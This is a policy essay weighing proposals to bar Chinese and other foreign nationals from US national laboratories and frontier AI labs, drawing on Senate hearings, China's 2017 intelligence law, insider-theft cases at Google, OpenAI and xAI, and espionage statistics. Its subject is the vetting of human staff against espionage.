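In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for Section 436 of its annual intelligence bill, which would have barred nationals of adversarial countries from the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Energy Secretary could have waived the ban where the benefit to national or economic security outweighed the risk. That year's defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy, did not include the provision. At a hearing on 20 February 2025, Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, blamed his predecessor's opposition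 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in Donald Trump's first term, supported the ban at that hearing. Department rules already required an official to approve Chinese scientists, but he believed that this power had passed to junior staff. He had heard that almost any employee could recommend a visitor, so a Chinese citizen on the staff might propose a delegation from China. Dabbar wanted the department to refuse such visitors unless a senior official granted a waiver. The three laboratories run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, already had a ban of this kind, and he suggested extending it to the rest. As a milder alternative, he proposed letting only under secretaries approve people from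 risky countries and showing Congress a list of the exceptions.

Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, accepted that Beijing can put immense pressure on Chinese scientists, but thought that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China. She also insisted on protecting the rights of ethnic Chinese people in the United States. Puglisi proposed a national centre to give institutions detailed public information about possible partners, and a pre-check to speed up collaboration for researchers who accept set standards. Her plan is much closer to contact reviews and background checks than to a ban.

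Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe worked on the atomic bomb although both came from countries at war with the United States. He called financial distress probably the leading warning sign that someone can be recruited, and complained that the department had just laid off 1,800 people, some with clearances. Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary in the Biden administration, said she had received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work, which she saw as a recruitment attempt. A nationality rule does not protect against such approaches to American officials.

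Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, stressed reciprocity. He said the laboratories had about 40,000 foreign scientists in a year, some 8,000 of them Chinese or Russian, while almost no Americans get into equivalent sites in those countries. His argument is about fairness between governments and does not depend on any of the 8,000 being spies.

Cotton promised to bring the ban back, and in March 2025 he and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access to the laboratories for nationals of adversarial countries. In June 2026 the bill had not passed, and they were still urging the Energy Department to act on its own authority.

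On 13 January 2026 Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright for a broader policy that would deny Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Their immediate concern was the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to build a shared AI and supercomputing platform at the laboratories. The order calls for strict vetting of the platform's users and outside collaborators. The senators argued that vetting was inadequate because the department had more Chinese applicants than it could examine and screeners might miss links to the Chinese Communist Party.

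The senators wrote that the department had approved 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024. These approvals admit people to a site or project and are not security clearances. The figure excludes Chinese citizens with permanent residence, and the senators estimated that there are "likely hundreds, perhaps thousands, more" of them, as quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Their proposed ban makes no exception for permanent residents, so it would cover people whom export law treats much like Americans.

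Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again in June with newer numbers, reported in IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). In fiscal year 2025 the laboratories recorded, for Chinese nationals:

- about 1,900 short visits
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 jobs
- more than 5,000 uses of research facilities, in person or remotely

The two senators asked how the department's security system accounts for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services on request. They also asked whether Chinese nationals can access export-controlled technology, and whether anyone had assessed the risk where many of them work in one place.

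These figures measure access, not theft. They cannot be added up to give a number of people, because one scientist might make several visits and log in to a facility dozens of times. They also do not show a trend, because the 2024 figure counts approvals, while the 2025 figures count visits, assignments, jobs and uses.

MeriTalk also mentions a private intelligence report that found 162 Chinese nationals had gone to Chinese universities and institutes between 1987 and 2021 after working at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. That is fewer than five a year, and returning to China is legal. However, Lee told the 2025 hearing that former laboratory researchers had helped China develop hypersonic missiles and deep-penetrating warheads. If so, the knowledge left much as algorithmic secrets leave an AI company, in the memory of someone who changes jobs. A ban would prevent future cases but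 do little about the 2,100 people already employed, who would take what they know with them when the department dismissed them.

### How far the laboratories resemble a private AI company

Both kinds of institution recruit the best scientists they can find from anywhere, and both hold knowledge that China's government wants. Both also face the problem that the researcher who most wants a foreign colleague admitted is often the person best placed to vouch for them. Dabbar's proposal to move approval up to a senior official would also work at a company, without reference to nationality.

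The government owns the national laboratories and pays for their research, so it can set the terms of entry, much as it does on a military base. It also has information that companies lack. Dabbar explained that counterintelligence officers at each laboratory screen employees and review travel, and that their office is part of the US intelligence community. If the Energy Department turns away a Chinese physicist, an official with access to secret information can at least weigh the case for a waiver. A company applying the same rule would mostly be guessing, and employment law would often forbid the rule.

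The two also differ in what a ban would protect. Much of the work at the laboratories is open science that the researchers intend to publish, and many of the Chinese nationals in the senators' figures came temporarily to use a scientific instrument. A frontier lab publishes much less of its most valuable work, so each person with access could reveal more, which strengthens the case for restricting access. But a ban would also be more disruptive at a company, because it would exclude permanent members of the teams that build the models.

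The existing ban at the three nuclear weapons laboratories is the closest parallel to a rule for the few people who can copy raw model weights. It covers only a small part of the laboratory system, where a single leak could be disastrous. The senators' plan to cover all 17 laboratories would be more like barring Chinese nationals from every job at an AI company, including work on its billing software.

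### The White House considers a bar, then offers help

Trump administration officials floated the idea of barring foreign employees at private US labs from access to frontier models, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited by Just Security. Industry objected, and the executive order of June 2026 did not include the idea.

As reported, the plan would have affected far more people than the senators' proposals for the national laboratories because it covered foreign employees in general, including Canadian and British researchers as well as Chinese ones. Although it was formally a limit on access, it would have worked much like a hiring ban at a company whose engineers use its newest models all day. The report does not specify how officials would have defined "foreign" or whether permanent residents would have kept their access. The plan never became a rule, but the export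 order on Anthropic's models that month briefly had a similar effect and revived the industry's fears.

The administration also took a gentler step in early June, when Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help the agencies may provide includes "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum binds the agencies, but a lab can refuse their help, and nothing in the offer requires a company to restrict anyone.

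The phrase about vetting leaves open whether agencies would check everyone who handles model weights or only the foreigners among them, and whether they would advise labs on running their own checks or judge named employees themselves. Khawam and Schnabel hope for help that keeps foreign researchers in their jobs, but the same arrangement could push them out if officials recommended against every Chinese national as a precaution and labs felt unable to disagree.

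State law is a further obstacle to such checks. California requires employers who use an outside investigator to disclose the inquiry and get written permission first, and it lets people request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Applicants for those jobs might then never learn that they lost an offer because the investigator confused them with someone else.

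In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework must address insider threats, among other risks, but the provision does not single out any nationality. Labs can ignore a senator's letter or decline the help offered in NSPM-11, but if the Pentagon writes the framework into its contracts, labs that want military business will have to comply.

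## The argument that Chinese nationals can be compelled to spy

Most proposals to treat Chinese researchers differently rest on the claim that Beijing can force its citizens to spy. On this view, even an honest engineer is a risk, because China's intelligence services can order them to steal and can punish a refusal. The claim gives hawks a reason to single out one nationality without accusing anyone of disloyalty.

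In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work.
2. The Chinese state can enforce that duty abroad, through relatives, passports and careers.
3. It wants the secrets of frontier AI.
4. Many employees of American labs are exposed to such pressure.
5. Vetting cannot reliably identify people who are under pressure or will come under it later.
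6. Chinese nationals should therefore face exclusion or special restrictions.

Mahmood argued to Congress in April 2026 that compromised insiders are a major threat to the labs and that China's National Intelligence Law leaves Chinese researchers "little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands". He added that a company's secrets are only as secure as the least trustworthy researcher who knows them. Senator Rick Scott had gone further in July 2025, saying "Any Chinese citizen on U.S. soil is compelled to spy on us", according to The Floridian's *New Bill Would Ban Chinese and Other Immigrants* (2025). A more careful article in National Review (2023) accepted that most Chinese companies and citizens overseas are honest and have no wish to pass data to the Communist Party, but called their "desire" irrelevant because the law requires compliance.

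### What the law requires

China's legislature passed the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) on 27 June 2017 and amended it the following year. It was China's first public law on intelligence work. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 7:** In accordance with the law, every organisation and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. They must also protect any intelligence secrets they know, and the state promises to protect those who help.
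- **Article 8:** Intelligence work must follow the law, respect and safeguard human rights, and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations.
- **Article 14:** Intelligence agencies, when working lawfully, may require state bodies, organisations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

Translators disagree about how forceful Article 14 is. Du and Yu (2020) write "may require". The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from its intelligence service, uses the milder "request". Murray Scot Tanner (2017) chose "may demand" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*.

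Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, thought China's 2017 intelligence law moved citizens' duties from defence to offence. A 2014 counterespionage law had mainly required them to protect national security and help stop foreign spies. The 2017 law required them to help with China's own intelligence work, but did not define "intelligence". Tanner found no provision that lets a person refuse, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

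Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, reads the law more narrowly. He argued in 2024 that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make citizens gather information. His best evidence is Article 11, under which the agencies should collect information about conduct that involves foreigners and endangers China's security or interests. An American lab's training methods hardly fit that description. But under Article 2, intelligence work also serves China's economic and social development, which easily covers advanced AI, so the text can support either reading.

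Hawks sometimes overstate the penalties. Tom Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, told senators that Chinese citizens "face imprisonment" if they do not cooperate. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work. Officials may recommend their dismissal, warn them or detain them for up to fifteen days, and may prosecute if the conduct amounts to a crime. The article does not mention simple refusal, but as Tanner pointed out, the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to assist, so an officer could treat a refusal as obstruction.

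The safeguards are weak too. Article 27 lets people report agencies that exceed their powers, but Tanner thought that companies, at least, might have to complain to the agencies themselves. Amnesty International examined a draft that contained the human-rights clause and still concluded that many provisions would conflict with China's national and international obligations. Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law, wrote in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police "are free to ignore" Chinese law when they see fit. If Cohen is right, Daum's narrow reading would not protect an engineer whom the security services wanted to use, and they could threaten that engineer without relying on Article 7.

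### Whether the duty applies abroad

Article 7 covers citizens without limiting the duty to those in China, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work at home and abroad. No article deals expressly with a citizen in California who receives a demand that would require breaking American law.

Hanna Carlsson's 2025 brief for the Swedish National China Centre, *Kinas underrättelselag*, concludes that China's intelligence law applies to Chinese citizens who live overseas. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached the same view in 2019, but it worked from an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun took the opposite position in an opinion that the telecommunications company Huawei commissioned to calm American regulators. It argued that Huawei's employees outside China are not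 within the law's territorial jurisdiction.

Chinese officials accept the duty but deny using it to make people break foreign laws. Vice-minister of foreign affairs Zhang Yesui said that citizens must assist intelligence work but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad, the Financial Times reported. Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang extended that assurance to individuals, saying China had not asked and would not ask them to break local law to supply data stored in other countries, according to *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The conviction of John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser who worked with Chinese intelligence, makes his assurance hard to believe.

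Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, has argued that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" because intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had in effect confirmed the obligation while trying to play it down. His distinction also offers little reassurance to an AI lab, since a government can describe almost any effort to catch up with a rival as defensive.

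US counterintelligence officials have described the danger more cautiously than Scott did. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, warned that the law "may force" Chinese nationals whom American companies employ locally to assist Chinese intelligence. The bulletin concerns companies operating in China, so the warning most obviously applies to an engineer in a Shanghai office, within reach of the police, rather than a colleague in San Francisco.

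Scott also treats a power to demand help as a standing order. Article 14 lets an agency call on a citizen for help. Until it does, the citizen has a general legal duty but no specific task. The first premise is therefore sound if it means that Beijing claims the right to call on any citizen, but it does not establish that an agency has called on any particular researcher.

### Pressure through relatives, passports and careers

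The second premise doesn't depend on how the legal dispute is resolved. Carlsson argues that the duty to help is older than the 2017 law, and that the party-state's power over people makes it hard for them to refuse, regardless of the law. The Canadian paper likewise lists compelled cooperation from citizens among the long-standing practices of China's services.

Chinese police cannot arrest Chen, the imaginary engineer, in San Francisco, but they could visit his parents in Hangzhou, question him on his yearly trip home or threaten his father's job. They could delay renewing his passport, which he needs for travel and for his American visa. If he hopes to work in China one day, they could also threaten his career there. He would have to take such threats seriously even if he thought Article 7 did not apply to him.

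Beijing has punished people beyond its borders. The Canadian paper cites the seizure of Hong Kong booksellers outside any legal process and the refusal of visas to critics. One of the booksellers, Gui Minhai, is a Swedish citizen, yet Carlsson notes that Chinese authorities insist he has taken back his Chinese citizenship. These cases show that Beijing can reach people abroad and is willing to disregard a foreign passport. But they concern books, criticism and the party's reputation, and none involves stolen technology.

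There is less public detail about pressure on researchers. Mahmood told Congress that Chinese spies are known to place "immense pressure" on Chinese nationals doing research abroad, and cited a May 2025 investigation at Stanford by Garrett Molloy and Elsa Johnson. Anna Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer who opposed closing the national laboratories, accepts that such pressure exists. Neither told Congress how many people were affected or how many thefts followed.

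The technology thefts that hawks describe in detail mostly have other causes. Mahmood's main example is Linwei Ding, whose thefts from Google he traces to a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers. He does not mention any threat to Ding or his family. Lyons opened his testimony with four case studies:

| Target | What happened, in Lyons' account | Threat to staff or relatives described |
|---|---|---|
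| American Superconductor | A Chinese customer recruited an employee to hand over source code | None |
| Nortel | Hackers linked to China's army had access for nearly a decade | None |
| Google | Ding took designs and promoted them to investors in China | None |
| Apple's car programme | Three separate theft cases | None |

These sources document both coercion and technology theft, but never in the same case. Witnesses picked these few cases to make a point, so we cannot infer from them how common coerced theft is. Coercion is also hard to detect. A threat to a defendant's mother may leave no record outside China, and the defendant might keep quiet to protect her, despite having good reason to tell an American judge.

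Lyons puts at least as much weight on reward as on compulsion. He says that Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists from abroad, offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with housing, laboratory space and company shares. The intelligence law also promises awards for important contributions, and protection for helpers and their close relatives if the work puts them in danger. An intelligence service has good reason to prefer a willing source, since a frightened one may go to the FBI.

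### Beijing's interest and the number of people exposed

Few people contest the third premise. Mahmood cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a gap that stolen secrets could help close. According to the Canadian paper, the 2017 law is a sign that the intelligence services will keep supporting economic growth, including through economic espionage. But coercing lab employees is only one way to get the secrets. Hacking and distillation (querying a model at scale to train another) carry less risk of exposure for the people doing them.

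For the fourth premise, Mahmood relies on a 2022 survey in which about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions had taken their first degree in China. He infers from where they studied that the vast majority are likely to be Chinese nationals, though some will have become Americans since graduating. The figure is not limited to companies, and it does not show how many of these researchers handle model weights or valuable algorithmic secrets.

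Chinese nationals vary widely in how exposed they are to pressure from Beijing. Beijing has little leverage over a researcher whose parents and siblings have all moved to California and who never travels to China. It has much more over one who supports elderly parents in Nanjing and plans to return there. Mahmood is probably right that many labs employ people whom Beijing could pressure. A lab could find out how many it employs, and in which jobs, only by asking employees about their ties to China.

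### Whether vetting can find people under pressure

The hawks' case against vetting appears most clearly in a January 2026 letter about the national laboratories from eleven senators, which Senator Tom Cotton's office published in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). The senators gave three reasons why proper vetting would not be a sufficient safeguard.

One objection to vetting is that there are too many applicants to examine. Those who raised it gave no figure for how many people the Energy Department's counterintelligence office can handle. A shortage of investigators is a reason to hire more or admit fewer applicants at a time, but it does not prove that the checks fail when investigators carry them out. A private lab that examined only the people able to copy its model weights would have a far smaller job, although the number of people grows quickly once the lab adds everyone who knows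 an important training method.

Their next reason, that China conceals people's links to the Communist Party, is harder to answer. Lyons adds that no American law requires foreign entities to disclose their part in talent programmes, so a technology company has no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme with military links. American investigators find Chinese records difficult to obtain or trust, so a review of Chen's past is less informative than a review of someone who has always lived in Ohio. The review is still useful because payments, travel and company registrations leave traces, and the lab has clear grounds to dismiss an employee who lied about them.

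The senators' last reason is that a scientist who does not currently work for the Chinese government can "be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they learned. Vetting at hiring cannot detect pressure that has not yet begun. Later monitoring may detect an unusual download, but it will not detect the phone call that prompted it or a secret that someone remembers and passes on.

This last problem, that people can change after vetting, applies to staff of every nationality. An American engineer can run up gambling debts two years after passing every check, and a naturalised citizen who passed can later learn that the police have called on an uncle in Wuhan. If this makes vetting useless, it is useless for the whole staff, and a lab has to limit the damage that any trusted person could do. Of the three reasons, only concealment makes vetting distinctly worse for Chinese nationals,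 and it makes the results less certain but not worthless.

The government can clear American citizens who have parents in China, which suggests that it does not treat such family ties as automatically disqualifying. Adjudicators also give credit for promptly reporting foreign contacts, which matters because the person who is approached is the one most likely to know about it. An engineer who expects to lose her job for having vulnerable relatives has a strong reason to hide threats against them from the security team.

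### Whether exclusion follows

Even if all five premises were true, Chinese citizenship would be a poor test of who can be compelled to spy. Carlsson warns that lacking it is no protection, because the state can use family or property in China to pressure someone who lives abroad. She adds that China's leaders tend to define who is Chinese by ethnicity and descent, sometimes over several generations. Lin, the imaginary American engineer born in Shanghai, would be as exposed as Chen if her parents still lived there, but a ban on Chinese nationals would not exclude her.

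Hawks could extend the rule to naturalised citizens, but that would mean restricting Americans because of where they or their parents came from. Many hawks reject that. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, urged state governments not to disadvantage Chinese Americans or Chinese visitors, since most are law-abiding and "have no connection to these threats".

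Hawks who rely on the text of Article 7 can draw a clear line at citizenship, but they have only a vague statute to show that people will obey. The threat is much more believable if they rely instead on what the security services can do to someone's family, but citizenship is then a poor guide to who faces it.

Other governments can pressure people through their families too. A Russian, Iranian or Saudi engineer may have relatives within reach of security services that do not need a statute to threaten them. Scott's bill would bar or deport any foreigner "subject to a law" that requires support for intelligence gathering, according to Campus Reform's *Senator Rick Scott bill targets foreign nationals aiding enemy intel*. It would not cover people from a state that coerced them without such a law. Governments can also use money or ideology to recruit people who have no foreign relatives.

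Hawks can reply that Beijing itself singled out Chinese citizens. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes foreign scrutiny of all Chinese citizens as the predictable result of a law that made their cooperation compulsory. This explains the suspicion, but a researcher who faces it did not write the law and may have left China partly to escape such demands.

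Supporters of exclusion can also say that a filter does not have to be perfect. A rule that misses Lin and Dalton, the indebted engineer from Nebraska, might still stop a theft by Chen, and one theft could be very expensive. Some invented figures show how strong this reply is. Suppose a stolen training method would cost a lab $10 billion, losing a researcher costs it $5 million, and excluding the researcher removes only half the expected loss because Beijing could sometimes get the method another way. Exclusion then pays for itself if the chance that this researcher would steal the method is above 1 in 1,000, since a thousandth of $5 billion is $5 million. Nobody could be confident that the chance is lower than that for an employee with vulnerable parents and full access.

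But the result depends heavily on the lab's other security measures. If dividing up projects and monitoring downloads would stop nine in ten such thefts, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 100. For someone who works on billing software and knows no secrets, the possible loss is so small that exclusion would make no sense at any realistic level of risk. The same calculation applies to Lin and Dalton, and might come out worse for either of them than for a Chinese citizen with no close family in China. It still requires an estimate of how often Beijing pressures lab staff and how often they give in, which the existence of a legal duty doesn't provide.

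The argument therefore supports closer scrutiny of exposed people in a few very sensitive jobs much better than it supports a general ban. Mahmood himself went on to recommend security standards and mock attacks on the labs. Matthew Erie, a legal scholar at Oxford, offers a model for this scrutiny from a related dispute over state laws that stop Chinese citizens from buying land. In *Chinese Property Ownership as a National Security Problem* (2024), he accepts that some Chinese buyers raise real security concerns but objects to the assumption that every Chinese person or company is an agent of the party. He wants judges to examine each buyer's actual relationship with the Chinese authorities, including why an individual came to the United States. He distinguishes a Chinese state company buying land beside critical infrastructure from a Chinese national who has lived in a US state for five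 years and wants to buy any property there.

Under that approach, a lab would ask Chen what his parents do, who pays him, how often he travels and whether he would report a threat. It could not verify some of his answers. The lab might reasonably give him the benefit of the doubt unless he would have a copy of the model weights in that job.

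## What espionage cases show, and whether nationality helps to find a spy

Few insiders at AI companies have faced court cases over stolen or intercepted information, so the public record covers only a handful of people, all of whom were detected. Three cases, at Google, OpenAI and xAI, are documented in enough detail to consider what kind of vetting would have stopped the person involved.

### Linwei Ding at Google

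Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning work in its data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and he continued for almost a year. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he pasted material from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google logged transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

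The trade secrets in the case covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the trade-secret material at more than 2,000 pages. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages in everything the engineer transferred, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

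By then Ding had two other jobs that he had not told Google about. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He was in China from the end of October 2022 until late March 2023, and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which he pitched at an investor conference in Beijing that November.

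Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it detected new uploads. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies, but he did not mention the 500 or more files he had taken earlier. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building that day, as well as on 4 and 6 December, to make it look as though Ding was at the office while he was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned of the Beijing pitch on 29 December and searched his network history. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

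In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that connection. They had evidence that in late 2023 he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and hoped to work with two state-controlled bodies, but the thefts they had charged had ended in spring 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding that Ding later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", and that nothing at trial tied his Chinese colleagues to it.

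The ruling undercuts the account Yusuf Mahmood gave Congress in April 2026, in which the thefts began with a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers. On the evidence that reached the jury, Ding was an entrepreneur who stole to start his company. Even so, China might have gained from the theft, and the US government still treats it as a national security matter. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected to him.

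Ding's theft convictions stand, though he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today (2026). Anthony Levandowski, who stole secrets from Google's self-driving car programme and became an Uber executive, got 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

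A criminal and employment check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, and a review of his foreign ties then would have come three years too early. Repeating the review every year might have raised questions about his five months in China. He would presumably have lied about the jobs, as he did to the investigator, but a search of Chinese company records might have turned up Zhisuan. Monitoring offered the best chance of catching him, because the uploads passed through Google's own network for a year. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google took 19 months to discover it.

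A rule against hiring Chinese nationals, or against giving them access to chip designs, would also have stopped Ding. His is the only one of the three cases in which the public record clearly shows that the hawks' proposal would have worked. But the rule would have excluded every other Chinese engineer in the same part of Google.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* that his LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta and studies at MIT and Berkeley.

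He is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say he planted the recorder, a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone wrapped in tissue paper, around 28 September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A court has ordered him held until trial, partly because of what prosecutors called his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

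Those ties are the most suggestive part of the case. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo in which prosecutors say Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI project. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. After his arrest, his wife and baby flew out on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and she left because of a visa problem. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

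Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for Saudi Arabia or with stealing a trade secret, though they warned that he could face further serious charges. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time of the arrest what, if anything, the device had recorded. The messages are ambiguous because Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI, and a Saudi engineer at OpenAI could expect offers from home whether or not he was a spy.

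Alfozan reportedly held a green card. If so, he was not a "foreign person" under US export law, and a lab that restricted only foreign persons would have treated him like an American. A rule about Chinese nationals would not have covered him either. A lab that required security clearances would have kept him out, but only because it would have excluded every non-citizen. A review of foreign contacts might have brought up the royal acquaintance, if he had disclosed it, and a sensible reviewer would have asked about the job offer. In the prosecutors' account, much simpler measures exposed him. Staff found the device, and a hidden camera filmed him apparently checking it.

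### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025 xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model to his own storage, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. It said it discovered the copying after he resigned, and that he then admitted taking files and trying to hide it. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but her order does not settle whether xAI's claims are true.

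The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor. xAI's complaint described an employee changing jobs within the same industry, although a manager who saw a Chinese name on the case might assume that Beijing was involved. Questions about the employee's relatives or travel would have been irrelevant. The useful safeguard was an alert for bulk copying, with closer attention to people who are selling their shares or about to leave.

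The legal categories also fail to match some offenders outside AI. Chenguang Gong took more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including designs for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches, and received 46 months in prison. The US Department of Justice announced that he was a citizen of both the United States and China, so a rule for foreign persons would not have applied to him. In Arizona, a citizen of Israel, which is not among the countries that worry China hawks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

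### What the larger counts can and cannot tell

A few cases cannot establish whether one nationality is riskier than another. Three larger collections come closer, but each counts something different.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, compiled from public reports. Its 2023 version lists 224 incidents. Chinese officials or soldiers took part directly in 49 per cent, private Chinese citizens accounted for 41 per cent, and 10 per cent involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. Nearly half the incidents were hacking, which no check on staff would prevent. The list is good evidence that China's espionage effort is large and persistent. But it includes only Chinese cases, so it can't be used to compare China with other countries.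 It also doesn't compare the number of thieves with the millions of Chinese citizens who have worked or studied in America.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the libertarian Cato Institute tried to compare rates of spying among foreign-born and US-born residents. He found 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies or as having committed related crimes between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. After dividing by population, he estimated the yearly chance of being identified this way at 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born resident and 1 in 13.1 million for someone born in the United States.

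The rate was therefore about six times higher among foreign-born people, which gives supporters of profiling some statistical backing. But the count is less useful as a guide for labs, partly because the related crimes include illegal exports, which people with business contacts abroad have more opportunity to commit. Nowrasteh also sorted people by birthplace, so Lin, the imaginary American engineer who left Shanghai at five, would be in his higher-risk group. Both rates are tiny because they cover the whole population, including children and farm workers. The rate among people with access to secrets worth billions must be far higher, but nobody has measured it.

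*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written by Katherine Herbig for the Defense Department's personnel research centre, PERSEREC, covers 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Those who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens, to have relatives or business abroad and to act from divided loyalties. Still, 65 per cent of them were born in the United States, and about two-thirds volunteered rather than being recruited by a foreign service. Hawks can fairly cite the growing role of foreign ties, but the study includes only American citizens, so a rule against foreign nationals would have stopped none of the spies in it.

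### How suspicion shapes the record

All three collections depend on who was caught, which depends partly on where investigators look. Suppose two groups of 1,000 employees each contain five spies. Investigators examine half of one group and a tenth of the other, and recognise 80 per cent of the spies they examine. On average, they will find two spies in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Anyone reading these results would conclude that the first group is five times as dangerous, and might send even more investigators there. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt called this a ratchet, because each round of uneven searching produces figures that are used to justify the next round.

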